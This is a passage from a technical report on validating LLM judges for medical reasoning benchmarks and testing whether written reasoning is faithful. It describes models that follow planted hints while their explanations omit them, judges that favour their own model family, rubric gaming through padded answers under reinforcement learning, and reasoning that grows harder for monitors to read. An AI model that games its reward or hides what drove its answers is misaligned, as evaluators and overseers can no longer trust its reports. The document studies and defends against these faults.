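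Even when a judge agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other, it may be making a different kind of error. Two physicians may each be stricter on different answers, and much of this disagreement cancels out in an average over many answers. If the judge's errors are mostly in one direction, however, grading more answers does not remove the bias. In Wang and colleagues' inference and multi-hop samples, 13 of the 15 disagreements were answers that the judge failed and the humans passed.

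### Designing a validation study

Human experts have done little checking of most medical LLM judges. In the scoping review, 13 of the 49 studies used no human experts, the other 36 used a median of three, and only five used 20 or more.

The review proposes MedJUDGE, a framework that ties the amount of checking to the possible harm. It groups requirements under validity, safety and accountability, and has three levels of risk. For research and teaching, a panel of experts from one site is enough. If a judge's output could indirectly affect patients, the panel should include specialists from several sites. If the output could directly affect their care, the framework calls for several institutions and a replication. The proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that following them makes judges safer.

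A random sample of answers may contain too few acceptable ones to test a chain judge. To estimate a recall of about 75% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 70 answers that physicians accept. At *MedMemoryBench*'s rate of 11 acceptable answers in 60, they would have to grade nearly 400 multi-hop answers to find that many.

It is cheaper to sample more heavily from the answers that the judge passed, but the calculation then has to correct for the imbalance. Suppose a judge passes 130 of 1,000 answers and fails 870. Physicians grade 100 from each group, and accept all 100 of the passes and 6 of the failures. The judge's recall seems to be 100 out of 106, or 94%. But 6% of the 870 failures is about 52 answers, so recall across the whole set is about 130 out of 182, or 71%. Bulla and colleagues similarly enriched their sample with errors, and they warn that the sample does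 not reflect how common errors were overall.

At least two physicians should grade every answer without knowing which model wrote it, what the judge decided or how the other physicians graded it. Each physician first gives an overall verdict, without seeing the benchmark's pass thresholds, and then marks every node and link as present, missing or contradicted. The overall verdicts test whether the thresholds match clinical opinion, and the detailed marks show where the judge goes wrong. If the judge agrees with physicians on the nodes but not on the links, the developer knows to rewrite the instructions for grading links.

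Marking each node and link also provides more data. Sixty answers to four-node questions give 240 node marks and 180 link marks. However, marks from the same answer or patient tend to be correlated, so the confidence intervals should account for this clustering.

When the two physicians disagree, a third can decide, but the researchers should keep the original marks. The consensus of several physicians is usually more reliable than one physician's opinion, so it is unfair to compare the kappa between a judge and the consensus with the kappa between two individual physicians. A fairer test compares the judge's agreement with physician A to physician B's agreement with physician A on the same answers.

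A few physicians should grade from the patient's record without seeing the reference chain. Otherwise, an error in the reference could mislead both the physicians and the judge. The scoping review also warns that the judge and the model under test may miss the same error if they have learned from similar data. A physician who starts from the record might catch either kind of error.

The researchers should also decide in advance which errors they can tolerate, because the judge with the best overall agreement may not be the safest. In Pakull and colleagues' study of letters to cancer patients, judges found between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors, depending on the model and prompt. The version of Qwen3-235B that found 90% had the lowest agreement coefficient, 0.52.

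## Common judging errors and how to test for them

Many of a judge's errors follow known patterns, so a developer can test for them by changing one thing in an answer and checking whether the marks change as they should. Comparing the judge with physicians takes hundreds of graded answers, and the agreement figure explains little about why they differ.

### Missing facts

LLM judges are much better at noticing something wrong in a text than something missing from it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that AI programs wrote from recorded medical consultations. They checked and repaired the notes, then made 495 copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

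Eight versions of a judge, all running on the same GPT-family model, rated pairs of notes, each made up of an original and a flawed version. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when facts were added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when facts were missing. Some versions flagged about 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

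Judges probably miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to check, which also makes deleted steps hard for trained graders to catch. Older judges had the same weakness. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which five open models averaged 95% accuracy on inappropriate content and 68% on missing content.

Rewording the prompt and asking the judge eight times made little difference. Giving one judge more room to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. The best scores, around 0.8, came from listing the facts in the transcript and then having the judge decide separately whether the note contains each one. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge such a list but still asked for one overall score, the judge reached only 0.63, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts.

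Even the best methods miss most omissions. A pipeline that lists the facts, grades their importance and checks each one caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single long prompt with the same instructions and room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes, at about a tenth of the cost. When a note had stated a fact twice and lost only one of the statements, the pipeline caught none of 57 omissions and the long prompt caught four.

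These results support using NCR, which checks each node separately, over CC, which is an overall impression. They also support using mandatory items rather than averages. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average, and complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage against 92.9% for flawed ones. In one test, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

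A chain judge can't detect that an answer is missing something if the reference doesn't list it. If the writer of the reference forgot to warn against restarting ibuprofen, answers with and without that warning get the same marks. A physician can find such gaps by reading a sample of high-scoring answers and noting what is missing, which the writer can then add to the reference.

### Invented facts that no criterion covers

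Checking a list of expected facts has the opposite weakness, because an invented statement doesn't reduce coverage. The pipeline's coverage score was 0.66 on added or altered facts, lower than the scores of all eight ordinary judges.

Suppose a model's answer for the invented patient includes all four nodes and three links, then adds, "For your knee, take 2 g of paracetamol every four hours." That is 12 g a day, three times the usual maximum. The answer still scores 100% on both NCR and CRC, because no node or link concerns paracetamol.

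In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with published marking criteria. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then had another model insert a single error into a copy of each answer. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, fabricated studies and missed contraindications. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

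On all three benchmarks, the original answer and its faulty copy most often got the same score. On HealthBench, the original beat the faulty copy only slightly more often than chance, with a paired score of 0.599. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the paired score was close to chance. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the criteria detected worst, although the clinicians agreed these errors mattered.

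The judge did better when given a criterion for each kind of error, catching 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors. But it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. Farrow and colleagues also tried splitting answers into claims and searching the web for support. On 380 pairs that had tied, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

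A judge of patient answers can check facts about the patient against the record instead of the web, which makes part of this job easier. That check should have its own score. General medical claims, like the paracetamol dose, need another source, such as prescribing information.

### Prompts and formats

A new prompt can make a judge flag more texts without making it better at telling sound texts from faulty ones, as in the omission tests by DeLucia and colleagues. In one of Fox and colleagues' tests, on texts with physician-labelled errors, adding an instruction to check completeness raised the share of faulty texts flagged from 88% to 97%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. When the researchers set both prompts to a false-alarm rate of 10%, the two prompts caught the same share of errors.

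Pakull and colleagues tried four setups for models judging German hospital texts: a simple prompt, detailed rules, worked examples and a group of models. No setup improved all three grading formats for any model. Detailed rules, which developers often add to make a judge more consistent, increased every model's average scoring error. Worked examples helped all six models choose between two summaries, but they lowered the share of harmful errors that one model found in patient letters by 15 percentage points. A prompt that works well for scoring may therefore work poorly for pass-or-fail checks.

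When a judge compares two texts, their order can also affect its choice. Swapping the order reversed 17% to 34% of the votes, depending on the judge. The usual fix is to run both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same text both times.

Chain judges usually grade one answer at a time, which avoids bias from the order in which answers appear. They may still be sensitive to the order of the nodes in the prompt or the fields in the output. A developer can test this by regrading about 50 answers with the nodes shuffled, and again with nothing changed. If shuffling changes many more verdicts than repetition does, node order is affecting the verdicts.

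Developers should also choose a prompt on one set of answers and test it on another. Fox and colleagues used an automatic search to find a prompt that gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 new consultations, that prompt scored 2.3 points lower than the one it was meant to replace.

### Preference for related models

Judges tend to favour their own answers and those of closely related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on tasks where code can check whether an answer meets each criterion. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that had failed a criterion if the answer was their own. Yes-or-no criteria therefore don't remove the bias. On HealthBench, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder the leading models.

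In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers without knowing which model had written them. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Marking criteria barely changed how much judges favored their own model's answers (1.22 places with criteria, 1.26 without).

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, lists hiding the model's name among the standard remedies, but the names were already hidden in this experiment. The text alone may trigger the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking the preference to familiarity, meaning that a judge favours wording it would be likely to produce. It also cites a warning that a simple comparison can make better answers look like bias.

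A developer can separate the two by having judges from several families grade the same answers. If only the related judge ranks a model highly, the quality of the answers probably isn't the reason. The best choice is a judge from a family with no model in the comparison. The next best is a panel of judges, although Pombal and colleagues found that this reduced the bias without eliminating it.

### Fluent and confident prose

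Judges may also reward the style of language models in general. Pakull and colleagues had judges choose between discharge summaries written by people and ones written by a Qwen model. Experts preferred the human version 85% of the time and the Qwen version 7% of the time, with the rest tied. A judge that the researchers selected for its agreement with experts chose the Qwen version 34% of the time. Judges from other model families favoured the Qwen summaries more than the Qwen judge did, so the researchers attribute the bias to surface style.

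*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with older models. The study took 157 questions from prostate cancer patients and compared a GPT-4 chatbot's replies with those of a Mayo Clinic care team. Clinicians rated the care team higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the chatbot higher only on empathy. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 rated the chatbot higher on all four.

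Neither study graded causal chains, so the size of the effect on those grades is uncertain. In the distillation study, however, the style-blind prompt roughly halved one judge's estimate of the increase in wrong reasoning steps after training. This suggests that tone can affect marks for reasoning too.

A developer can test for a bias toward confident prose by writing the same wrong causal chain twice, once in plain, hesitant sentences and once in the confident style of a textbook. Both versions should fail on the same link. If the confident version passes, the developer can require the judge to quote the words that state each cause and effect before marking the link. This should make the judge rely less on its general impression, although it may not remove the bias.

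### Changing the judge

When Wang and colleagues changed the judge, the overall scores of Mem0 and at least one other system changed. The table covers all six systems they regraded. GPT-5.1 had written the answers for all six.

| Judge | Letta | MemRL | A-Mem | Embedding search | Mem0 | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.21% | 46.37% | 44.84% | 42.15% | 39.20% | 33.93% |
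| GPT-5.1 | 47.69% | 42.98% | 44.34% | 40.78% | 35.03% | 35.07% |
| GPT-4o | 54.13% | 47.20% | 45.12% | 43.30% | 38.93% | 35.29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.75% | 50.02% | 49.91% | 46.11% | 48.32% | 37.79% |

Letta came first with every judge, but its score ranged from 47.7% to 57.8% depending on the judge. Across five repeated runs with the usual judge, it ranged from 49.7% to 52.6%.

In Wang and colleagues' table, ReMem came last except under GPT-5.1, where Mem0 was last by 0.04 points. The paper says ReMem was last throughout, but the difference is far too small to matter. Gemini scored Mem0 9.1 points higher than Claude did and MemRL only 3.7 points higher, although the paper describes Gemini's higher scores as uniform. Subtracting a fixed number from Gemini's scores would therefore not reproduce Claude's.

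Two of the six question types in these overall scores are graded without a judge, so Letta's average on the other four must have differed by about 15 points between the strictest and the most lenient judge. The table doesn't show how much of that difference came from multi-hop questions.

GPT-5.1 was also the strictest judge for five of the six systems, although it had written all the answers. It could still prefer its own writing, since a strict judge can grade its own answers more leniently than others. But this preference would probably have raised all six systems' scores together, with little effect on their ranking.

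Developers should compare two scores only if the same judge produced both. When a company is withdrawing a judge model, developers can grade a set of old answers with both the old judge and the new one. This shows how much scores have changed overall and whether any system's scores have changed more than the others'.

### Listing the whole record

The MedMemoryBench prompt has no penalty for surplus facts, so a system could reach an NCR of 100% by listing everything in the patient's record. Each patient has about 250 stored facts by the end of the year, or roughly 13,000 tokens. The systems could write up to 10,240 tokens per answer, which is enough to list most of those facts.

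A bare list would still fail the benchmark because it states no causal links and gives no conclusion. With partial credit, however, listing the invented patient's record would earn four of the seven items in her chain, or 57%, the same score as the answer that skips the kidney result. A system could also list several possible causes of her kidney trouble, and the judge might credit the right one and ignore the rest.

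This risk is inferred from the scoring rules, and Wang and colleagues do not report any system exploiting it. The published evidence is indirect. Longer answers scored higher on Med Evidence Bench. Farrow and colleagues cite Sharma (2026), who found that negating a sentence strongly affects HealthBench scores, while adding irrelevant text affects them far less.

A judge's preference for padded answers poses a greater risk if a developer uses the score as a training reward. Testing alone does not encourage padding, but reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model to make higher-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Even a small scoring advantage for padding can add up over thousands of adjustments until long lists become the model's normal style.

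Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), cited by Farrow and colleagues, showed that training a model on marking criteria can make its answers more complete but less factually accurate. A judge's bias towards machine-written text could also reinforce itself. Genovese and colleagues report that G-Eval's developers raised this concern after their judge scored model-written summaries higher than human-written ones that people preferred.

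A penalty for irrelevant and wrong facts makes padding less profitable. In this illustration, each irrelevant fact costs a tenth of an item and each wrong fact costs a whole item:

Score = (items right − 0.1 × irrelevant facts − wrong facts) / all items

| Answer | No penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% |
| Complete, plus an invented kidney stone | 100% | 86% |
| Kidney result skipped | 57% | 57% |
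| The four nodes and 40 irrelevant facts, with no reasoning | 57% | 0% |

The penalty for irrelevant facts should be small, because the judge will sometimes misjudge relevance and a heavy penalty could teach the model to leave out useful warnings. The penalty for wrong facts should be larger. A simpler safeguard is to let the model cite no more than, say, eight facts from the record, which code can enforce. The developer should also score the model's answers with a second judge that isn't used in training. If the reward rises while the second judge's marks stay level, the model has probably learned to score well with the first judge without improving its answers.

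### A short test set

Before trusting a judge, a developer can take a correct answer to each of about 30 questions and make five altered copies. For the invented patient, the marks under the MedMemoryBench rules should be:

| Change | Example | NCR | CRC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The complete answer | 4/4 | 3/3 | Correct |
| Deleted node | Remove every mention of her kidneys | 3/4 | 1/3 | Incorrect |
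| Changed value | A filtration rate of 48 instead of 38 | 3/4 | 3/3 | Incorrect |
| Reversed link | "Feeling sick has made the metformin build up" | 4/4 | 2/3 | Incorrect |
| Harmless paraphrase | "By May your kidneys were filtering 38 ml a minute, down from 62" | 4/4 | 3/3 | Correct |
| Padded answer | Add 20 true but irrelevant facts, such as her flu vaccination | 4/4 | 3/3 | Correct, with a lower score if there are penalties |

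The marks on the original and paraphrased answers matter as much as the others, because they show whether the judge fails every answer. The developer should also check that the judge failed each altered answer for the right reason. A second padded copy, with one invented fact among the true ones, tests the separate step that checks facts against the record.

Someone has to confirm that each alteration worked. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of their attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in it or the note no longer read naturally.

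The results need a separate line for each kind of change, since a judge that never notices reversed links could still have a good average. Thirty examples of each kind are enough to identify a bad judge but too few to confirm that a judge is good, because one that catches all 30 changed values could still have a true detection rate as low as 89%. The set is small enough to rerun whenever the model, prompt or software changes.

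Real answers are messier than test answers with planted errors, so a judge that passes the test set still needs a trial on real answers graded by physicians before anyone sets its pass mark. When Fox and colleagues applied their two best methods to real notes without adjusting them, the pipeline flagged 22% of apparently sound notes, up from 2.7%, and the long prompt flagged 44%, up from 6.2%. Some of those flags may have been right, because the earlier review of the notes could have missed omissions.

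## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even a judge with none of these faults would grade only text, and the model being graded can write a perfect reasoning chain after its computations have determined its recommendation. Before that model writes its first word, it has processed the question and whatever it was given of the patient's record, which may already make one recommendation far more likely than the others.

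Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning may not have produced the answer. The model can pick its advice for the invented patient from the words "metformin" and "nausea", then write out the reference chain as an explanation.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, produced such explanations on purpose. They put 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked them again with an added hint that named one option as correct. When the hint was right, each model answered 99 or 100 questions correctly, up from between 87 and 91 without it. The hint changed 9 to 14 of each model's answers. A program that searched the explanations found no mention of the hint, so a physician reading them would have seen only clinical reasons for a correct answer.

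When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of its 100 explanations, and the other two models never did. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which may have discouraged the models from mentioning the hint. But Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it, so the explanation did not reliably show what had influenced the answer.

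### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's process faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it.

They argue that human judgments of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject answer keys written by people, because these reflect what a model should have done, and a test of faithfulness has to work on wrong answers too.

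A reference chain is a key of this kind, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, node coverage and causal correctness measure plausibility, however accurately the judge applies them. Suppose a model had reacted only to "metformin" and "nausea". The answer "pause it, because metformin often causes nausea" would then be more faithful than the full chain but would get a lower mark.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree because an explanation is an approximation. A few sentences cannot describe everything that happened in a large computation, so for some inputs the explanation will not match what the model did. A critic who looks hard enough can find such an input for any method of explanation. Every method then fails a yes-or-no standard, which doesn't help someone who has to choose a model. Jacovi and Goldberg would instead ask how faithful the explanations are for a particular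 model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. A hospital might learn, for example, that a model's explanations are dependable for drug doses but not for diagnoses.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning process directly, so they test it indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The tests used in medical studies mostly change something in the question or the written reasoning, then check whether the answer changes.

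### Removing a cited concept

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 medical exam questions and name the key clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

CFS = |{*c* ∈ *C* : *A*(*q* \ *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)}| / |*C*|

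CFS stands for causal faithfulness score. *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A*(*q*) is the model's answer to the full question, and *A*(*q* \ *c*) is its answer to the question with concept *c* deleted.

In one case, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart, and her mother had taken lithium. Asked what further tests would probably find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder.

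| Concept the model cited | Answer after its removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal features at birth | Same |
| Heart defects | Different |
| Mother's substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different |
| Low parathyroid hormone | Different |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60.

Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues infer that models often reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then add plausible clinical reasons.

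Unstable answers could produce some of the same pattern. When the researchers asked each unedited question ten times, the models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. At those rates, two runs of an unedited question would differ at least 12% of the time on average. If answers varied as much at random in the removal test, about half of the 23.3% might be unrelated to the missing concepts. The paper reports no control that asked the unedited question again. Models' answers probably also vary more on questions they get wrong, so almost any edit would change more of those answers.

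It is also unclear what the researchers deleted in the newborn's case, because DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion and does not appear in the case as printed.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on their three models. Each reasoning step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers replaced the quoted words with a "redacted" marker, one step at a time, and asked the question again. They called this removing a step, although they edited the question, not the reasoning. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

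The researchers also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. They had compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

A low rate in either study doesn't show that the models failed to use what they cited. Afolabi and colleagues redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from a question about a baby boy who also had silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. The next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a model that had used this clue could still find it there.

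Findings can also be redundant. If any two of three findings are enough for a diagnosis, removing them one at a time never changes the answer, so even a doctor who had used all three would score 0 out of 3. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, which is often untrue of a patient's symptoms. Redundancy may also help explain why correct answers survived more deletions, since several findings usually support a correct diagnosis. Removing findings in groups would give a better estimate.

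### Editing the question or the chain

An experimenter can also change a clue's meaning instead of deleting it. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". They then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed.

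In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. After the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

They had stored the reasoning of only 11 of the 14 models. Those 11 produced these results on 10,615 edited questions:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
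|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The main result is that in 72.9% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. That figure came from a program that searched for the new words and so could have missed paraphrases, but the figure was 74.3% when an LLM judge checked for meaning instead.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. The 72.9% therefore depends mainly on the reasoning's failure to mention the edit. That omission is a real fault when the model repeats the old fact, as with mountain sickness. It is much weaker evidence of a fault when the edit changes a patient's age from 45 to 75 and age is irrelevant to the question, because a good doctor might not mention age either.

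The clearer warning may be the 16.6% of cases where the edit changed the answer but the written reasoning gave no sign of it. Random variation probably doesn't explain these cases, because the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next word. Meditron-7B, whose reasoning often broke down, accounts for a large part of this group, but the share is still 13% without it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues also edited the reasoning itself. They cut it short, deleted a step, changed a number or swapped two steps, then removed the answer and had the model continue from the damaged text. Of the 14 models, 11 stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. But the question was still in the prompt, so a model could detect the damage or solve the problem again. The result shows that the models didn't need an intact chain, but they may still have used the original one.

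These questions may also be too easy to require written steps. Across nine of the models, asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points compared with asking for the answer alone. A question that joins four facts from a year of consultations has more to work out in writing. The questions are also public, so models may have seen them in training. When the researchers reordered the options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%, which suggests that it relied on the position of the correct option. Afolabi and colleagues also moved the correct option, but their three larger models kept most of their accuracy.

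### Decorative and unfaithful reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not cause the final answer. "Unfaithful" is a stronger criticism because the reasoning must also misdescribe what did cause the answer.

A model might work out internally that the invented patient's kidneys are too weak for her dose, decide on its advice, and then write down the same argument. The written chain would be decorative because the advice didn't depend on writing it, but it would still accurately describe the model's reasoning. If the model had reacted only to the words "metformin" and "nausea", the same chain would be both decorative and unfaithful.

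Damaging the written chain cannot distinguish these two situations, because the advice would stay the same in both. Changing the kidney result in the record can help, since only a model that used that result should change its advice in response.

A doctor can still check decorative reasoning against the record, but can't assume that correcting a step in it will correct the model's advice.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

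Xu, Gao and colleagues examined the reasoning of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. These models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Bolla and colleagues also tested several small models. Stronger models may behave differently, and there is evidence of change in two directions.

Larger models follow their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, more closely, according to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026). But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a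 model's control over what its written reasoning contains.

The OpenAI researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning, but they expect that reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial decrease in monitorability and a much larger set of tasks that the model could complete without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind likewise described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although it still found the written reasoning legible and informative.

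These findings are not specific to medicine, but they make it more likely that a strong model can combine four facts about a patient before it writes anything. If such a model's written chain scores highly, the model may have reasoned soundly, but not necessarily in the written chain.

### Changing one value in the record

A developer can add a direct test to a judged benchmark by changing one fact in the record and asking the same question again. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, did this with questions about scientific papers. They changed one fact that determined the answer, corrected every passage that depended on it, and checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer. They then measured how often a model kept its old one:

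Bypass = (answers correct on the original that stay the same after the edit) / (answers correct on the original)

Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on feedback from a larger one. Its accuracy on the original papers rose from 49.0% to 52.4%. The test showed that bypass also rose, from 20.1% to 35.8%, so the model had become less responsive to the evidence, which the accuracy figures did not show.

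Medicine already has a set of paired cases. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which contains 217 pairs of short cases about the health of mothers and children. The two cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis. A typical failure is to keep the diagnosis that fitted the original case. The same design could work on a long record:

1. Choose a question that the model answered correctly, and one value on which the conclusion depends.
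2. Change that value wherever it appears, along with anything derived from it.
3. Have a physician approve a new reference chain and conclusion.
4. Give the assistant the edited record from the beginning, so that no memory program still holds the old value.
5. Ask the question about ten times with each version, and have the judge grade each answer against the reference for that version.

For the invented patient, the developer could change the May filtration rate from 38 to 92. The earlier value of 62 should change too, perhaps to 94, because a sudden rise from 62 to 92 would need its own explanation. The developer would also have to remove any note about weak kidneys. The patient's 2,000 mg of metformin a day would then be well within the limit, and a build-up of the drug would no longer explain her nausea.

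The advice to stop ibuprofen might rightly stay the same, since ibuprofen can upset the stomach. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the model used the kidney result. The advice on her metformin is better evidence, especially if the model has to say whether her current dose is still suitable.

| Reasoning about the edited record | Verdict on the dose | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the normal result | Suitable | Reasoning and conclusion both followed the record |
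| Uses the normal result | Too high | The conclusion did not follow the stated reasoning |
| Still describes weak kidneys | Too high | The model ignored or never retrieved the new value |
| Still describes weak kidneys | Suitable | The value affected the conclusion in a way the reasoning does not describe |

Repeated runs separate these patterns from random variation. If the model calls the dose too high in 9 out of 10 runs with the original record and 1 out of 10 with the edited one, the edit lowered the rate of that verdict by 80 percentage points. A harmless edit, such as a new date for her flu vaccination, should barely change the rate.

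The cost is manageable because only correct answers need to be tested. The best system in MedMemoryBench passed about 61 of the 191 multi-hop questions, so one edit per question would require about 1,200 new answers. The physicians' time would account for most of the cost.

Even a result in the first row of the table would not show that the model had reasoned through every written step. The model might simply associate a low filtration rate with a lower dose of metformin, and add the ibuprofen because the explanation reads better with a cause. To test the link to ibuprofen, the developer can make another edit that deletes the drug and leaves the rate at 38. The model should still lower the dose but no longer attribute the fall to ibuprofen. Each edit tests one dependence, and models with different internal processes could still pass every test. Researchers with access to a model's internal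 computations could investigate further, but Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had traced causes at that level.

A model can also follow the record and still show poor judgement. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with invented words, unrelated medicines, household objects or poisons. Nine models mostly drew conclusions as if the altered reports were sound. One model interpreted "SIM cards" in a trial report as possibly meaning a flat material that the body could absorb. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points on average.

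A model that uses any value it is given could do very well on the changed-record test. The developer should therefore include a few impossible values, such as a filtration rate of 920, which a careful model would flag instead of using.

A benchmark should report the faithfulness result alongside the chain score, as a separate figure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a faithfulness test into three parts, which are the comparisons it makes, how it assesses the model's responses and how it combines the results. A benchmark that publishes only "80% faithful" leaves out all three. Readers learn much more from "The dose verdict changed correctly for 49 of 61 patients after an edit to one laboratory value."
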